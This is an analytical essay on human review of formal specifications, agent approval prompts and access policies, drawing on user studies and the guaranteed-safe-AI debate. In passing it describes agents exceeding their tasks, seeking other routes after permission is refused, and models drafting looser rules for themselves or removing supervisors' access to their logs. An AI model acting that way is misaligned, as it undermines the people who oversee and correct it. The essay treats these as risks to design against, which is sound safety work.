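Temporal logic is a language for describing how a system behaves over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Engineers use it to specify hardware and robots. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a talk on robot planning that opened with a short introduction to this logic, which contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two of the paper's researchers were there and decided to find out how common such mistakes are.

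They tested two classes of university students who had just studied the logic, and 29 researchers who had used it before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

| Wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Students, 2022 | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 24% | 15% |
| English to formula | 47% | 47% | 28% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose a building's doors must be locked whenever the alarm is on. The formula "alarm implies locked" constrains only the first moment, so a verifier would accept a system that unlocks the doors if the alarm is on an hour later. The correct formula is "always (alarm implies locked)". When reading formulas, many participants misunderstood "until". In this logic, "the valve stays shut until the pressure drops" also requires the pressure to drop at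 some point. About half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 missed that.

Translating a formula correctly is easier than judging whether it is the right formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested the harder task with 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

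Participants tended to approve specifications. When a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were especially overconfident. Rewriting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley and colleagues (2024) added practice exercises, some with feedback. Accuracy was 65% overall, and the exercises had no significant effect. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were much shorter than those in any real system.

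This was a hard test, because participants had to imagine every plan that a specification allowed, which a verifier can do for them. The results are therefore a stronger argument against asking people to read formulas unaided than against specifications in general.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to everyday programming. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition written by a model, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. Their opening example is a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model might propose the postcondition that if the function returns true, the list must contain two unequal numbers whose difference is below the threshold.

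The check looks reasonable but has two faults. It checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returns false passes. It also ignores pairs of equal numbers. For the list [2, 2] and a threshold of 1, the function should return true because the two numbers are zero apart, but the check rejects that answer.

The programmers recognized 74% of correct postconditions but only 49% of incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. Inaccurate explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the postconditions, and a newer model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

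Suppose reviewers with those detection rates check 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are faulty, roughly the error rate of AutoCedar's finished policies. They approve 51 of the faulty specifications and 666 of the 900 correct ones, rejecting the other 234 correct ones. About 7% of the approved specifications are still faulty, compared with 10% before the review. Policy conditions differ from Python postconditions, so the real figures would be different, but a review of this quality would add little safety.

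AWS recommends Cedar partly because auditors without a technical background can understand it, and gives a rule about bulk discounts as an example. Many people could probably understand that rule. But Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to understand, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Approval fatigue

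Many AI agents ask for permission before each action, so they don't need a specification. A person then judges one concrete step at a time, which should be easier than judging a rule, but an agent can ask hundreds of times in a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity call this fatigue a core vulnerability.

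Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

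Better wording can't fix every prompt, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Sending a spreadsheet to a colleague is normally harmless, but not if the agent copied everyone's salaries into it ten minutes earlier.

Users could instead set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other methods. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow",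 "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| Method | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model decides which actions to refer | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, although after correction for multiple comparisons only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. The rules mostly postponed decisions, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group.

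Fatigue doesn't explain this well, because the group with its own rules answered fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that explanation. Some approvals may also have reflected what participants wanted. Nearly all participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

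In the second group, the model referred all seven excess actions to participants, who still approved 46% of them. The prompt described each action neutrally and didn't explain that it went beyond the task. Referring actions to a person is therefore only a partial safeguard, even when the model refers the right ones.

A verified policy applies the same rule to every request without human input. But it can't keep an agent to its task if the policy allows more than the task requires. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. Agents also look for another way when a user refuses permission, so a reviewer has to consider what the permissions allow in combination.

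### What to put in front of a reviewer

A tool can show the reviewer the whole policy, a few small conditions, a list of changed permissions, or concrete requests. Reading the whole policy seems the most thorough, but people do it badly. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave 41 software engineers and graduate students two tasks with policies in Amazon's language. In the first task, several narrow statements surrounded one broad statement that opened every storage folder. In the second, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. They worked first from the policy text and then from a computed summary:

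| Question | Policy text | Computed summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy open? | 61% correct | 100% |
| Which access did the edit add? (none) | 44% | 95% |
| Which access did the edit remove? (none) | 39% | 93% |

To produce the summary, the tool computes an exact pattern that matches every resource the policy allows. This pattern can be unreadable: one was more than 4,000 characters long, although the policy allowed access only to the music files and lyrics for one album. A language model then shortens the pattern, and the tool counts how many names both versions match. If the overlap is below a threshold set by the user, the tool displays the exact pattern. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect match for important reviews, because a summary that is 99% right could omit the one folder that matters.

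The participants saw every policy twice, so practice probably explains some of the improvement. The researchers estimate that practice alone could have raised the last figure from 39% to about 70%, still well short of 93%. The study used only two scenarios, and on the second task a solver could have proved the policies equivalent without any human review. The study is still good evidence that people review the effects of a policy better than its text.

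A list of changed permissions is shorter still. AWS's comparison table has one row for each combination of user type, action and resource type. The table shows the reviewer which action to check, but a verdict of "more permissive" could mean that the policy allows one extra request or a million.

Small conditions, such as those AutoCedar presents for approval, let the reviewer compare one sentence with one line of Cedar. No one has yet tested how well people do this task. The results for Python postconditions suggest that a careful reader can still misjudge a short condition, and that an inaccurate English version beside it could make such mistakes more likely.

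A concrete request is easiest to judge. Anyone at the company can answer "May a finance manager on the office network pay an unapproved invoice at midnight?", but each answer settles only one case. A solver can make the questions more useful by choosing requests for which the old and new policies, or two readings of a requirement, give different results. I expect a summary of the changes followed by a few such requests to work better than any single format, though none of these studies tested the combination.

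Programs are harder to summarize than policies. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate Python into structured English using mostly fixed rules, so that the English keeps details a model's summary might leave out. Two programmers checked whether bugs in model-written code were still visible in the English. They could recognize 156 of 191 bugs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 from Claude Opus 4.7. In most of these cases, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The rest mainly involved details of Python, such as the meaning of a library function's arguments.

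Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the user's request left something unspecified. For example, a model might drop records that the user expected to keep. A proof against a specification taken from the same request could easily miss this, but a reader who knows the purpose of the data might catch it. The two programmers could see the failing tests and error messages, so their figures measure how many bugs a reader could see, not how many an ordinary user would notice. The system therefore highlights suspicious passages and asks a specific question about each.

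### When a model approves the specification

If people approve too readily, a company might have a model approve specifications instead. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) compared models' judgments with those of three human annotators. It concludes that models can usefully flag specifications that probably contain errors, but are not reliable enough to make the final decision.

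Vatsa and colleagues gave reasoning models a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, and asked which requests it would allow. The models were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would presumably do better, but they are unnecessary here because Cedar or a solver can compute the answer exactly. Models are more useful for questions that no solver can settle, such as whether "the producer" in a requirement means the producer of this album.

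AutoCedar's model reviewer failed on questions of that kind, approving the mistakes behind all 19 of AutoCedar's wrong policies. A second model from a different family settles objections to the intent map that remain after three rounds. It can overrule an unnecessary objection, but it isn't assigned to look for mistakes the first reviewer missed. An optional audit of the finished policy, by a model from a different family than the one that wrote it, could catch some of those mistakes.

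Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. If two reviewers each miss half of the faulty specifications, a quarter will get past both when their mistakes are independent, and half will when they miss the same ones. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case, particularly if that model also wrote the specification.

Proofs can't substitute for this review. *AuXSpec* (2026) presents a set of programming problems whose specifications went through both human review and proof. Of the 14 specification errors in its 300 test problems, human review alone found 9. In each of those 9 cases, the researchers had already proved that the specification agreed with an executable version of it. The proof succeeded because both versions contained the same error.

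The risk is different when a model drafts the rules that will limit it. AWS's AgentCore already has a language model draft the Cedar rules that control agents. An agent with broader permissions can finish more tasks, so a model trained to finish tasks could learn to write looser rules, even without any plan to escape control. The generic checks would not flag a rule that is loose but coherent.

A solver can compare the new rules with the old ones, so the company can let a model tighten its own rules but send a person every change that would allow a request the old rules blocked.

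Removing permissions can also be dangerous. An agent that edits the company's policy could remove the security team's access to the agent's logs, and the solver would correctly report that the new policy allows nothing new. The company therefore needs to set a limit on what the agent may do and a minimum set of permissions for the people who supervise it, and the agent must not be able to change either.

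A reviewer should also check where each fact in a rule comes from. In AWS's discount rule, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, while the model supplies the order quantity in its request. Limiting the quantity works because the tool acts on the same number that the policy checked. A rule that permits refunds when "the customer has complained" would be much weaker if the model fills in that field. The model could always claim a complaint, and the verifier would still prove that the rule permits refunds only after a complaint.

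### The size of the statement

In the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people read one line and machines checked 17 million. Reviewers of other artifacts can expect a similar reduction in reading only if the specification is much shorter than the artifact.

Let *S* be the number of lines of specification that people have to read, and *A* the number of lines in the artifact. If a line of specification takes *k* times as long to read as a line of the artifact, then reviewing the specification takes this fraction of the time needed to review the artifact:

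*k* × *S* / *A*

If a specification takes five times as long to read per line as the artifact, reading it instead saves time only when it has less than a fifth as many lines.

"No path to the internet" is a favorable case. Suppose a company has 200 routers and firewalls with 500 lines of configuration each, or 100,000 lines in all. The property is that no packet from the payroll servers can reach an address outside the company. Writing it down, along with a list of the payroll servers and the company's address ranges, might take 20 lines, or 1/5,000 as many. Even if each of those lines took ten times as long to read as a line of configuration, reviewing them would take 1/500 of the time needed to read the configurations. A tool that analyzes where packets can go would check the configurations against the property.

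But reviewing the property doesn't check everything that reviewing the configuration would. A network that drops every packet also satisfies the property, but a person reading its configuration might notice that staff could no longer reach the payroll system. The ratio measures the effort of checking one property, not how much of the original review that property replaces. Adding properties closes this gap but makes the specification longer.

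A full list of who may do what is an unfavorable case, because a complete specification will be about as long as the list itself unless the permissions follow a pattern. Suppose a company has 10 teams and 20 folders, and decides separately whether each team may open each folder. That is 200 yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of permissions. Fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions are shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one set in a thousand can have a description that short.

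Real permissions usually follow patterns, such as letting each team open its own folders, and a well-written policy is short because it already uses those patterns. In AutoCedar's album example, the reviewer approves four conditions, and the finished policy has four rules made from almost the same expressions. The reviewer also has to approve the schema and the intent map, so the specification is longer than the policy. Its benefit in this example is that each piece is small and linked to a sentence in the requirements.

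Reusing a specification can reduce how much people have to read. If they review it once and a verifier checks 50 versions of the artifact against it, each version requires a fiftieth of the reading. This works well when an agent keeps rewriting code to make it faster, since the required behavior stays the same. It helps little with permissions, because people usually edit an access policy to change what someone is allowed to do, which means changing the specification too.

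Most programs fall somewhere between these cases. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant for a module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which would make review manageable. One example is the rule that a token's total supply equals the sum of its balances. However, Bursuc and colleagues note that some benchmark specifications directly repeat the algorithm. Reviewing one of these means reading the program again in another notation.

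Another advantage of mathematics is that the statement usually comes from someone other than the prover. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have studied its consequences ever since. Experts had vetted the formal version in Mathlib, and the same definitions appear in many other theorems, so an error in them would probably have caused problems elsewhere. A company's network rule may have been written last month by one engineer, or by the model that wrote the configuration. Nobody else builds on it, so a mistake could go unnoticed until it causes an incident.

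The statement also serves a different purpose. Unlike a theorem about zeta functions, which remains true whether or not anyone finds it useful, a rule about payments has to match what the company wants, and that can change.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to apply the same method to AI systems that act in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that it is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Like the case for proof-carrying code, their argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. People can therefore use a powerful AI's work without understanding or trusting the AI. Even a superintelligent system can't do something that is provably impossible, so they want both software and hardware to come with proofs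 of meeting requirements set by people.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely.

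In these terms, Cedar's world model is the schema and the rules for evaluating a policy. It can be exact because people designed the whole system. No such model exists for the physical world, and the argument of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) rests on that difference. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the approximation behind it. In Dickson's view, the threats that worry people most are too complex to model in the necessary detail, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before the dangers arrive.

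Proponents can answer that a guarantee can be useful without predicting the world, by restricting an AI to actions whose effects people already understand. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body, but proving that a synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list would not. This answer is convincing for the machine's software. But biologists must still decide what belongs on the list, and someone must make sure that the machine runs the verified software and that nobody has another machine. Like stale personnel records and unchecked database access, these are problems that a proof about the software doesn't solve.

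The debate about ordinary software is less polarized. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann uses the seL4 operating-system kernel to show how much work proofs used to take. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its 200,000-line proof took 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI to greatly reduce that work, and says a model's false claims do no harm in a proof because the checker rejects them. The remaining difficulty is writing the specification, which Kleppmann considers far easier than writing the proof. AI could help translate between English and formal language, and Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable.

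The evidence since then supports the first half of that prediction more clearly than the second. AI models now routinely write long proofs. But researchers with experience of temporal logic got 28% of their formulas wrong, and about one in ten of AutoCedar's verified policies was wrong because of its translation. Whether such error rates are acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. They might be acceptable for a photo-sharing app, but not for a contract that holds $100 million.

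In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, suggests a way to avoid much of this translation. A simple program that is slow but obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, and AI can prove that the two always give the same result. Programmers can run and test the simple version, which they can't normally do with a logical formula. This suits tasks such as sorting, searching or compressing data, where the simple program is short and people agree on the right answer. It helps less with an access policy, which is already about as simple as a program can be, and where the hard part is deciding who should have access.

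Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. They base their optimism on progress in theorem proving, where AI tools went from solving 21% to over 82% of one set of problems within a few years. Later results on their own Lean tasks show that they were right to expect rapid progress on proofs about code. The analogy with mathematics is weaker for the specifications themselves, some of which are weak or badly translated in the same benchmark.

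### Conditions for replacing review

These arguments suggest five conditions that a domain must meet before a verifier's verdict can replace a person's reading of an artifact:

1. The artifact has an exact meaning, and its possible inputs form a defined set.
2. People can state what they want precisely, and can check that statement more easily than they could check the artifact.
3. A sound verifier exists and usually reaches an answer.
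4. The running system follows the artifact, and the facts it relies on are true.
5. Whoever writes the artifact can't also change the specification without approval.

Computer-checked mathematics meets all five when people have fixed the statement in advance. The fourth takes work in other domains, but mathematics meets it almost automatically because a theorem doesn't have to be deployed and doesn't depend on personnel records.

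Advice doesn't meet several of these conditions. Suppose someone asks an AI whether to accept a job in another city, and it writes two pages in favor of moving. Ordinary prose has no exact meaning that a solver could use. The relevant inputs include the person's health, family, savings and hopes, most of which the AI doesn't know. People also can't state precisely what would make the advice good, and two friends who know the person well could reasonably disagree about it.

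Looking at counterexamples, the usual remedy for an uncertain specification, doesn't work here either. Anyone who sees a midnight payment can tell it is wrong, but a bad outcome doesn't show that advice to move was wrong. If the person moves and is unhappy a year later, the advice may still have been sound, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed.

A verifier could check parts of the advice, such as whether the rent and salary figures add up, whether the quoted notice period matches the contract, and whether the tax calculation follows the published rates. These checks would catch real mistakes, but an answer that recommends nothing and contains no figures would pass all of them, so training a model to pass them could encourage vague advice. A reader might also trust the rest of the advice more because the arithmetic had been verified, much as programmers became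 more confident when they read an inaccurate explanation.

Narrower questions can meet the conditions. Whether a patient should take a drug is a matter of advice, but a verifier can check a dosing program against every limit in a published table of maximum doses by patient weight, because medical experts have already agreed on the table.
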